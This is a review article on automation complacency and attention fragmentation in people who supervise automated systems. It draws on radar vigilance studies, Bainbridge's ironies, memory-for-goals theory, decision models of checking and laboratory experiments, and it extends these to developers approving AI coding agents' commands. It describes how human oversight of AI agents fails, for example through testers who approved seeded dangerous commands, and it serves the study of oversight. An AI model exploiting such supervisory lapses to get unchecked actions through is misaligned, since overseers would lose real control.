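# Automation complacency and attention fragmentation in human supervision of automated systems

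## Supervising automation and the two ways checking fails

Automation complacency and attention fragmentation are two reasons people who supervise automated systems miss errors. A complacent supervisor checks too little, usually because the system has been right so often. A supervisor with fragmented attention tries to check, but interruptions and other tasks break up the checking. Research on the subject goes back to radar operators in the Second World War and later expanded to cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. Much of the newest work concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.

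A supervisor here is a person who monitors an automated system, reviews its output or approves its actions, and whose job is to catch its errors. Law and company policy rely heavily on supervisors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. They object that rules and product notices tell users to review and double-check while giving them almost no means of doing so.

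### Three forms of supervision

Some supervisors watch a running process. For example, a pilot using autopilot scans the instruments and takes over if something looks wrong. The pilot gets no cue for when to look, and a fault may occur in the next minute or not for years. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

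Other supervisors review finished output. For example, a doctor opens a chest scan on which software has marked suspicious spots, and decides whether to agree. The doctor has a definite thing to check and some say over how long to spend on it, but usually cannot see how the software arrived at its marks.

The third form is approval before the fact. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, long asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, a routine described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent waits, the developer reads the command and clicks. A good check at this point prevents damage, where a reviewer of finished work can only repair it. But the request tends to arrive while the developer is busy with something else. (In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated check as the default on most of its plans,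 as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.)

Supervising AI agents combines the three forms. The same developer may approve commands, glance at the agent's progress and read the code at the end, all within an hour. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person overseeing the agent is also trying to get their own work done with its help.

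### Complacency, bias and trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less thoroughly than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and missing errors as a result. Someone who checks less than before is therefore complacent only if the error rate and stakes warranted more checking.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. Many said they read output closely for important work but accepted it quickly when the work was trivial or time was short. One had checked the system's work at first and stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Whether that was complacency depends on how often the system went wrong afterwards and how serious each error was, which interviews can't establish.

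Automation bias, a related idea, means giving an automated recommendation too much weight. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a doctor misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow. Automation bias is hard to separate from complacency, since a doctor who barely looks at the unmarked parts of a scan will also commit omission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and finds them in experts as well as novices.

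Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour that depends on the automation being right, such as accepting its output without a check. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances then determine whether the person acts on it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because engaging it takes more time or effort than it saves. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with grave doubts about a system may accept its output unchecked because the queue leaves no time to check it. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, which therefore cannot replace a record of what people checked.

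People can also trust automation too little. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with their automated controllers. Checking everything also has drawbacks.

### Attention in pieces

An interruption is an event that makes a person suspend a task they intend to resume. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the resumed task. Attention fragmentation is the breaking of a monitoring or review task into short pieces by interruptions, task switches or self-chosen diversions. In *No Task Left Behind*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 information workers in detail and described fragmentation by how long people stayed in one activity and how often they were interrupted. They found that the work was normally fragmented.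 The study covered office work in general, so it offers a way to measure fragmentation but does not show how fragmentation affects people's ability to catch errors.

Task load is distinct from interruption and refers to how much a person's other, concurrent tasks demand. A pilot who hand-flies through a storm while monitoring an automated fuel system has a high task load but may have no interruptions. If a reviewer takes one phone call on a quiet afternoon, the call is an interruption but adds little task load.

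A missed error can look the same whether it comes from complacency or from fragmentation. Suppose the software leaves a small nodule unmarked in the lower left lung. One radiologist, who has read several hundred scans with this software and never caught it missing anything, checks only the marked spots, agrees with them and signs. A colleague who distrusts the software always sets out to search the whole lung, but a phone call interrupts the search halfway through. The colleague resumes a little past the stopping point, skips the lower left lung and signs. Both reports omit the nodule, and in both cases the hospital's records show the same scan, the same software output and a signed report. A warning about over-reliance might help the first radiologist but would not help the colleague, who needed a marker showing how far the search had got.

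### Time on watch and loss of skill

Two further causes could produce the same missed nodule. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. He had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that they missed many more of the skips after the first half hour, and that a break completely restored their performance.

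Complacency does not explain the decline in performance on the clock test, because the observers looked for the signals themselves and had no automated aid whose good record could make them complacent. Fragmentation does not explain it either, since performance fell in people who did nothing but watch. In one variation, some observers also had to listen for a telephone message. Waiting for it lowered their overall performance, but their detection rose sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. The encouragement, rather than the interruption, may have caused this improvement. Still, an interruption that would disrupt a half-finished review may help a tired observer.

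Attention can decline sooner or later than half an hour into a task. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, cite lifeguards whose detection drops within ten minutes and process-control operators who sustain attention for up to 45. Psychologists disagree about the cause. One theory holds that attention is a limited resource that runs down with use, another that repetitive work becomes automatic and the mind drifts. A newer theory attributes the decline to weakening control over competing thoughts. Sharpe and Tyndall find gaps in all three theories, but they regard the decline itself as among the most robust findings in attention research.

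The other cause is loss of skill. A radiologist who has relied on the software for years might look straight at the nodule with full attention and fail to recognise it, and more looking would not help. An interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study felt their programming skills "getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code. Mitchell and colleagues treat this decline as a separate problem with its own remedies, because people can lose the ability to judge the work even while they dutifully read it.

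### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's much-cited *Ironies of Automation* (1983) connects vigilance, skill and complacency in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people the work they do worst. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

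Relying on Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed, but someone has to notice when the alarm itself is faulty. Operators do not monitor well when the equipment has run acceptably for a long time, which is complacency, though Bainbridge did not call it that. Managers used to make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the trend is out of control.

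The plant has a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, more quickly and taking more factors into account. The operator cannot verify these decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the job, it is unclear why it should be preferred when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

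Taking over is no easier, because manual skills fade without use, and so does the operator's running picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators valued this picture enough to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. An operator who must suddenly intervene lacks both the skills and the picture when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

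The paper reports no new experiment, and parts of it claim more than the evidence allows. Mackworth's observers detected fewer signals after half an hour, but this does not show that the task was impossible. The point about checking a superior decision-maker is strongest when the checker must redo the decision at the machine's speed. A reviewer with a finished document and plenty of time has an easier task. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that AI agents fully restore the old difficulty, because an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them, though they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. But plenty of supervision does not require superhuman ability. Developers can often see that a command is dangerous by reading it, so when they approve such commands, there must be another explanation.

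### Telling the causes apart

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded error, a known error placed among real outputs to test whether reviewers catch it. The testers stopped the command 143 times, a catch rate (the share of errors that supervisors detect) of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

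The decline looks like complacency, with testers learning from one harmless prompt after another to stop reading, but a vigilance decrement would also produce it. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start. The 17% figure is more striking because it means that about five in six testers missed the command even when the session had barely begun, before boredom or a long run of harmless prompts could explain much. Habits from earlier work may explain some of these misses, as may low stakes, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Fragmentation may also have contributed, because the prompts interrupted other work.

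In Anthropic's usage records, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most commands are probably safe, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they can be selective, though people also find more to dislike in a plan than in a routine command.

Experiments can measure how far a system's good record reduces checking and how an interruption affects a check already under way. Experimenters set the error rate or choose when to interrupt, then count what people miss. It is harder to establish whether the two failures occur together and whether one makes the other worse, because that requires studies that vary both the error rate and the interruptions in the same task.

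Laboratory findings do not show how often any of this happens at work. Observation and usage records capture real behaviour but seldom list the errors that were there to find. Surveys and interviews add reasons and habits, but people cannot report a lapse they never noticed. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Accident investigators can reconstruct a failure with real stakes in great detail, but they see only the cases that ended badly, not the many shifts on which the same inattention did no harm.

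An approval log shows how many items reviewers approved, but an employer can't use it to calculate how many errors they caught without knowing where the errors were. Seeding the work with known errors provides that information. Bainbridge cautioned against a related practice, in which managers artificially make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it.

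## Models of how a supervisor divides attention

Judging that a supervisor checks too little requires some idea of how much checking would have been right. In decision theory, a single output is worth checking when p × d × L exceeds c, where p is the probability that the output contains an error, d is the probability that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the value of the time and effort a check takes.

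Suppose a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix, a check takes 4 minutes, and checks catch 80% of errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the average check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes of repair time. That is more than the 4 minutes the check takes, so the supervisor should check. If the system improves until only 1% of outputs are wrong, the average check saves 2.4 minutes, and the supervisor should stop checking. The break-even point is one error in 60 outputs.

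A better system can therefore let more errors through. The worse system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a supervisor who checks every output misses 4. The better system makes 10 errors, and the supervisor, who has rightly stopped checking, misses them all. The total time lost still falls, from 5,200 minutes (4,000 of checking and 1,200 of damage) to 3,000 minutes, all of it damage.

### How long to read and when to look

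Under the rule, a reviewer either checks a draft or does not, but reviewers can also choose how long to read. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to find an error. In the paper's example, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, while an error that gets through wastes 600, so each find saves 590 minutes. Another minute of reading saves more time than it takes only while more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, still contain an unfound error.

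The best reading time is therefore 5 × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, where q is the system's error rate and ln the natural logarithm. The reviewer should read each draft for about 12 minutes if the error rate is 10%, about 4 minutes if it is 2%, and not at all if it is below 0.85%. At both 10% and 2%, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The catch rate therefore falls from about 92% to 58% as the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, even though the reviewer reads for the best time in both cases. The constant 0.85% depends on Lijo's assumptions about how the reviewer searches for errors, and it varies under other assumptions.

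Someone who watches a running process has to decide when to look. In *Attention when you need*, Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues (2025) worked out the best policy for an observer who waits for a faint signal and for whom attention takes effort. Right after a look that finds nothing, the observer can be fairly sure that no signal is present. That confidence fades until another look is worth the effort. Constant watching was never the best policy. If concentrating hard took disproportionately more effort, the observer did better to start with a low-effort glance and look harder only when the glance suggested a signal.

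In the model by Matthew and colleagues, the best observer looks more often when signals are frequent, brief or valuable to catch. A rare fault therefore justifies few looks, and the observer may miss it if it comes and goes between them. The task's timing was matched to a rodent vigilance experiment, so the model is a guide to efficient looking rather than a description of how control-room staff behave.

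*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) applies similar reasoning to drivers who have a second task, a visual search. In the simulation, the expected quality of the driving drops while the driver's eyes are off the road and recovers when they return. The expected quality stays higher with driving automation on, so the simulated driver has less reason to look back. It can therefore be sensible for drivers to look away from the road more often in automated driving than in manual driving.

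### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed signals do not prove complacency. An operator with several instruments can't look at all of them at once. Even the best schedule for checking them leaves each one unwatched some of the time, and the operator will miss some of the faults that occur then. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out the best schedule and find that the operator checked the instruments less often than it requires.

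Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame implied by the word "complacency". They write that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

The arithmetic above supports them, since a supervisor of the 1% system who checks nothing catches no errors but still follows the rule. But the objection only rules out inferring complacency from missed errors. Researchers can instead count the checks and compare them with what the rule requires, much as *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does with earlier flight-simulation data. A supervisor of the 2% system who checks one output in three is checking too little, however many errors occur that week.

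The comparison depends on whose loss L represents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing the effort of careful review against its benefit. When the damage from a missed defect feels remote, shallow review is rational even for a person who means to be careful. If another team will spend the 300 minutes on repairs, the reviewer's own L may be close to zero. Skimming is then reasonable for the reviewer but far from enough for the organisation. It counts as complacency if the stakes in the definition are the organisation's, but it happens because another team has to repair the defects the reviewer misses.

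The error rate raises a similar problem, because supervisors act on what they believe it to be. In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, someone who failed to perceive the risk has p wrong, while someone who accepted it has p right but sets L low or c high. Accurate figures on the system's errors would help only the person who has p wrong.

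Underestimating the error rate can waste a lot of time. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but a reviewer believes that only 1% do. With Lijo's figures, the reviewer reads each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, but dealing with the extra missed errors makes the total time per draft 33.5 minutes longer. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer loses much less time by erring on the side of distrust.

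Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The instructions also stated the costs of checking and of mistakes. Human supervisors are seldom given these, and most have to estimate the error rate from experience.

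### How a good record reduces checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey modelled how experience with automation changes attention. In their model, a person's inclination to leave the automation alone depends on the automation (such as its reliability and consistency), the person (such as their attitude to technology) and the situation (such as how many other tasks they have). This inclination leads the person to pay less attention to the automation or to the raw information behind it.

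Because the automation is usually right, a person who checks it less usually saves effort with no visible harm. This strengthens their inclination to skip checks, so they check even less. The feedback loop can continue for as long as the system performs well. When the person notices a failure, they resume some of the checking.

The loop is dangerous because supervisors who check less also find fewer errors. In the example with a 2% error rate, each check misses one error in five, so a supervisor who checks every output finds errors in only 1.6% of them. This is below the break-even rate of 1.67%, so a supervisor who mistakes it for the true error rate will wrongly conclude that checking is no longer worthwhile and stop. One who checks half the outputs and assumes the rest are correct will estimate an error rate of 0.8%.

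Short runs without an error are also common. About 45% of supervisors who check 50 outputs from this system will find no error, and may well decide that it makes none. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Few people keep such a count, and those who have stopped checking have no new results to count.

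Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments they reviewed that complacency occurs when other manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The effect of competing tasks fits both their model, in which attention given to one task is unavailable for another, and the checking rule. When a busy operator looks at the automation, something else goes unattended, so c is higher and fewer checks are worth making. An instruction to be careful would not change the decision of an operator who follows the rule, because the consequences of checking or not checking stay the same.

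Under the rule, a supervisor who knows the true error rate has no reason to check less after a hundred good outputs. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, however, those outputs can draw attention away without any decision by the supervisor. Attention may also lapse during a check, so that a reviewer looks at a wrong number without taking it in. The rule can represent this only as a low value of d.

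### Memory for goals

Neither account covers the supervisor who begins a proper check but does not finish it. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) presents the main theory of what happens to an interrupted task. A goal here means a person's mental note of what they intend to do, such as "search the lower left lung next". Altmann and Trafton argued that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get confused with each other. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special store, stacked so that the right one is on top when needed.

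In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Activation is

m = ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since they first formed it. Dwelling on a goal raises n quickly and makes the goal strong. When the person turns to something else, n stops growing while T carries on, so the activation decays.

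A radiologist might spend two seconds fixing the lower left lung in mind as the next place to search. The model assumes that a person can call up a goal about ten times a second, so n is 20 and the activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. If the phone then rings, activation falls to 1.26 after 30 seconds of conversation and to 0.59 after two minutes. The decline is faster at first, with activation falling by the same amount each time T quadruples. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports from various studies that people resume more slowly and make more mistakes after long interruptions than after short ones, which this decline would help to explain.

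The radiologist has also formed new goals during the call. One formed two seconds ago, such as "write down the patient's number", may again have an activation of 2.65. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. A suspended goal's activation is usually below this level. Activation fluctuates at random, so the radiologist might still retrieve the suspended goal by chance, but can't rely on that.

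A cue brings the old goal back. The cue is something in view or in mind that is linked to the goal and gives it extra activation. The person must notice the cue together with the goal before the interruption, to form the link, and must meet it again afterwards. The cue should also be linked to few other goals. For the radiologist, the edge of the lower left lung on the screen could be the cue, if the radiologist noted it before picking up the phone and the same image is still there after the call. If the screen has locked or gone back to a list of patients, the cue is gone.

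Altmann and Trafton expected the interruption lag, the seconds between an alert and the interruption itself, to matter a great deal. While the phone rings, for example, a radiologist can choose a cue and connect it with the next step in reading the image. They suggested that operators could learn to do this. A written note or a mark on the image would help more, because the radiologist would have less to remember.

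The 2002 paper tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must often set one move aside to make another first. Its account of phone calls and alarms was a prediction. In later experiments, Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that people responded slowly when they returned from an interruption, then sped up over about ten responses, or 15 seconds. Altmann and Trafton attribute this to people recovering the context piece by piece, with each piece helping them retrieve the next.

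### Repeated and skipped steps

An interrupted supervisor can lose time by resuming slowly and miss errors by resuming in the wrong place. Trafton, Altmann and Ratwani, in *A memory for goals model of sequence errors*, extended the theory to tasks with a fixed order of steps. In their model, a person forms a brief memory of each step when preparing to carry it out. After an interruption, they retrieve the most active of these memories and continue from there. If chance fluctuations make an older memory the most active, the person repeats a step.

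A person can skip a step when an interruption falls between preparing the step and doing it. The radiologist decides to search the lower left lung, forms a memory of that decision, and then answers the phone. After the call, the radiologist's latest memory is of the lower left lung, so the radiologist assumes that part is done and moves on. Trafton and colleagues mention a second possible cause, in which each step also activates the steps after it, the nearest most strongly, so a later step may come to mind too early.

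In one experiment, 15 students filled orders for ships on a computer by following a fixed series of steps. In half the trials, 15 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted the work twice, and nothing on the screen showed the students where they had stopped. They made errors on 9.3% of the actions that followed an interruption, compared with 0.9% in trials without any. In 63.5% of these errors, they repeated the step they had just completed.

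The students repeated steps more often than they skipped them. For a supervisor, repeating is the less serious error, because rereading a page takes a few minutes while skipping one leaves it unchecked. However, the students heard a tone whenever they took a wrong step and could not continue until they had corrected it, whereas a reviewer who skips a page gets no such warning.

Much supervision also has no fixed order of steps. *A registered report on interruptions during visual search* notes that people doing a visual search, such as reading a scan, must remember which areas they have already searched as well as what they are looking for. A running process also changes while the operator is away, so an operator may remember exactly what they were about to do and find that it is no longer the right thing to do.

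*Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* found only partial support for the theory in a changing task. As the theory predicts, people with more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) were more accurate after an interruption. The theory also predicts that they would resume faster, but working memory did not affect resumption lag. Researchers also disagree about whether goals decay at all. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* considers a rival explanation, in which people suppress the old goal to switch to the new task and must later overcome that suppression. If so, even a very short interruption could make the old task harder to resume.

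### Joining the two accounts

For a supervisor to catch an error, three things have to happen. The supervisor must start a check, complete it, and see the error when they reach it. The catch rate is then

P(check started) × P(check completed) × P(error seen)

where the second probability applies to checks that the supervisor has started and the third to checks that they have completed. Complacency mainly lowers the first and interruption mainly lowers the second. The formula treats an abandoned or partly skipped check as worthless, which is too harsh, since half a check finds some errors. The numbers below are invented to show how the two failures could combine.

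| Situation | Check started | Check completed | Error seen | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Complacency alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Interruption alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both, acting independently | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Both, with interruption also reducing starts | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Even without either failure, the supervisor misses about a third of the errors, because the catch rate is the product of three probabilities that are each only fairly high. When both failures are present and neither affects the other, the catch rate falls by about half.

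Interruptions could also make people start fewer checks. In the example at the beginning, a check took 4 minutes and saved 4.8. If a supervisor returns from a phone call to a longer queue, the same check may also delay other work by a minute, bringing the total to 5 minutes, more than the check saves. Parasuraman and Manzey's model also suggests that people would start fewer checks, because the backlog is one more task competing for attention. In the last row of the table, this effect reduces the share of checks started from 0.60 to 0.45 and the catch rate to 0.25.

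The effect could also go the other way. A complacent reviewer's checks may be so short that they are seldom interrupted. If that raised the share of checks completed from 0.70 to 0.80, the catch rate with both failures would be 0.38. Interruptions might even increase the share of checks started, if they refresh a tired supervisor as breaks refreshed Mackworth's observers.

### Predictions that experiments can test

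One way to distinguish the checking rule from Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop would be to tell supervisors the true error rate, keep the stakes and workload fixed, and let the system run without a mistake for a long time. The amount of checking will stay the same if supervisors follow the rule, but will steadily fall if the feedback loop is at work. Making checks quicker or mistakes more serious is less informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which people engaged more with checking under both conditions, as the rule predicts, but Parasuraman and Manzey's model also allows for the influence of the situation.

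Memory for goals instead predicts that how often supervisors lose their place depends on the length of the interruption, the warning before it and the cues on the screen. The system's past reliability should make no difference, so a suspicious supervisor should lose their place as often as a trusting one. A marker showing where the supervisor stopped should increase the share of checks they complete without affecting how many they start. Honest information about the system's errors should increase the number of checks they start without affecting the share they complete.

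The last two rows of the table are relevant to whether the two failures make each other worse, but a careless analysis can misread them. Complacency alone lowers the catch rate by 22 percentage points, and interruption alone lowers it by 14. Subtracting both from 65% gives 29%. If the two failures are independent, however, the result is 34%, because an interruption can't spoil a check that nobody started. A researcher who expected 29% and found 34% might wrongly conclude that each failure weakens the other. The correct test is whether interruptions reduce the catch rate by the same fraction in complacent supervisors as in careful ones.

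Such an experiment needs about 450 errors in each of two groups to distinguish a catch rate of 34% from one of 25% by the usual statistical standards. But complacency develops only when errors are rare, and at an error rate of 2%, each group would have to review 22,500 outputs. Experimenters can get more information from each participant by using clicks or eye tracking to record which checks people start and how far they get. These records also distinguish a supervisor who seldom looked from one who was always called away, even if both had the same catch rate.

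## Experiments on reduced checking of reliable automation

NASA's incident-reporting system for aviation had a code for complacency by the 1970s, but it recorded only that someone had judged a pilot complacent. In the early 1990s, a laboratory at the Catholic University of America produced experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) believed the evidence they reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* was the first of its kind.

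### A computer that watches the gauges

The researchers gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. Participants did two of them by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switching pumps to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. A computer did the third, monitoring four gauges. When a pointer strayed from its normal range, the computer usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed it within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key.

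Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability, the computer caught 14 and left two for the participant. At low reliability, it caught nine and left seven. In one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, high for half the participants and low for the other half. In the other group, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 faults to catch every ten minutes.

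The researchers expected the constant group to do worse. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group caught significantly more faults in every later ten-minute block. Its catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the two hours, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

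The two groups had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. A vigilance decrement can't explain the gap either, because both groups spent the same amount of time on watch.

One result fits badly with the idea that people check less because a system is reliable. Within the constant group, participants whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes did not differ significantly in detecting failures from those whose computer missed two, although under the checking rule they had far more reason to look. The researchers, somewhat surprised, concluded that the steadiness of the reliability mattered and its level did not, at least within this range. But the subgroups were small, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment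 in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

### One task or three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. When participants also had two manual tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation had variable reliability. When monitoring gauges was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

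A steady record therefore made people miss failures only when they also had another task to do, as one would expect from both the checking rule and Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may also stop updating their estimate of a system's reliability and rely on an old one. The study did not test this idea, because its participants had only one task.

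Other tasks also interfere with monitoring when people have no automated monitor to rely on. In a companion experiment in the 1992 report, participants watched the gauges themselves. They responded faster to faults when a computer took over tracking or fuel management, but the benefit shrank with practice.

Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but also to catch any faults the computer missed. A participant who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. Both groups received the same instructions, which therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups but may have lowered the detection rate in both. The researchers also counted missed faults rather than how often participants looked at the gauges, which leaves the experiment open to Moray and Inagaki's objection.

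### Rare failures

No airline would accept a monitor that misses two faults every ten minutes. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies with more realistic reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers tested whether they would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system and was worse on displays that took more thought to check.

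Participants trusted the more reliable systems more and monitored them less well. This doesn't show that trust caused the poorer monitoring, because high reliability could raise trust and separately make checking seem less worthwhile. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall.

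Some people may monitor automation poorly because they are generally inattentive. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study of 40 undergraduates who did the same three kinds of task as Parasuraman's participants. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about reliance on automation did worse at both monitoring the automated system and tracking. If they had only shifted their attention from the automation to their manual work, they should have tracked at least as well as the others. Scores on the reliance questionnaire also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

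Testing people on one rare failure is realistic but imprecise, because each person provides only one yes-or-no result. If 10 out of 20 participants notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Testing them on frequent failures is much more precise but less realistic, because supervisors of good automation seldom face frequent failures.

### Counting the checks in Berlin

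Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded participants' checks of an automated aid as well as the errors they missed. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and the aid gave a diagnosis. Participants could accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could use the clicks to record which readings each participant checked.

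The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis with certainty. Simple faults needed two readings, and harder ones needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two adjustments to the system, to see how it responded. The researchers measured complacency by the share of these steps that a participant took before ordering a repair. This gave them the standard of proper checking that Moray and Inagaki had said was missing.

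In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) applied this measure, which their group had introduced in 2008, to 56 engineering students. The students trained for hours, passed a test on the system's faults and were explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses because it was not perfect. Fourteen then worked without the aid. The other 42 used one of three versions of it. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

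Before that failure, the students took 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, and this share did not fall over two hours of correct diagnoses. They did drop readings that were useful but not essential. They had learned to check more efficiently, but a count of total looks alone would have shown a decline that could be mistaken for complacency.

The students skipped steps mainly where checking was laborious, taking 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip steps on the hardest faults, usually the adjustments. They never had to make adjustments after accepting a diagnosis, and may have stopped thinking of them as part of their job.

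Even so, 18 of the 42 students with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Taking the aid away would still have led to more errors overall. On the other 18 faults, students with the aid were right almost every time, while students without it were right about 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, unaided students averaged about 1.7 wrong diagnoses and aided students about 0.4. If students kept accepting 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did better without it.

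### What one early failure changed

In the same paper's second experiment, 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs. For half of them, its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

| First diagnosis of the session | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
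|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
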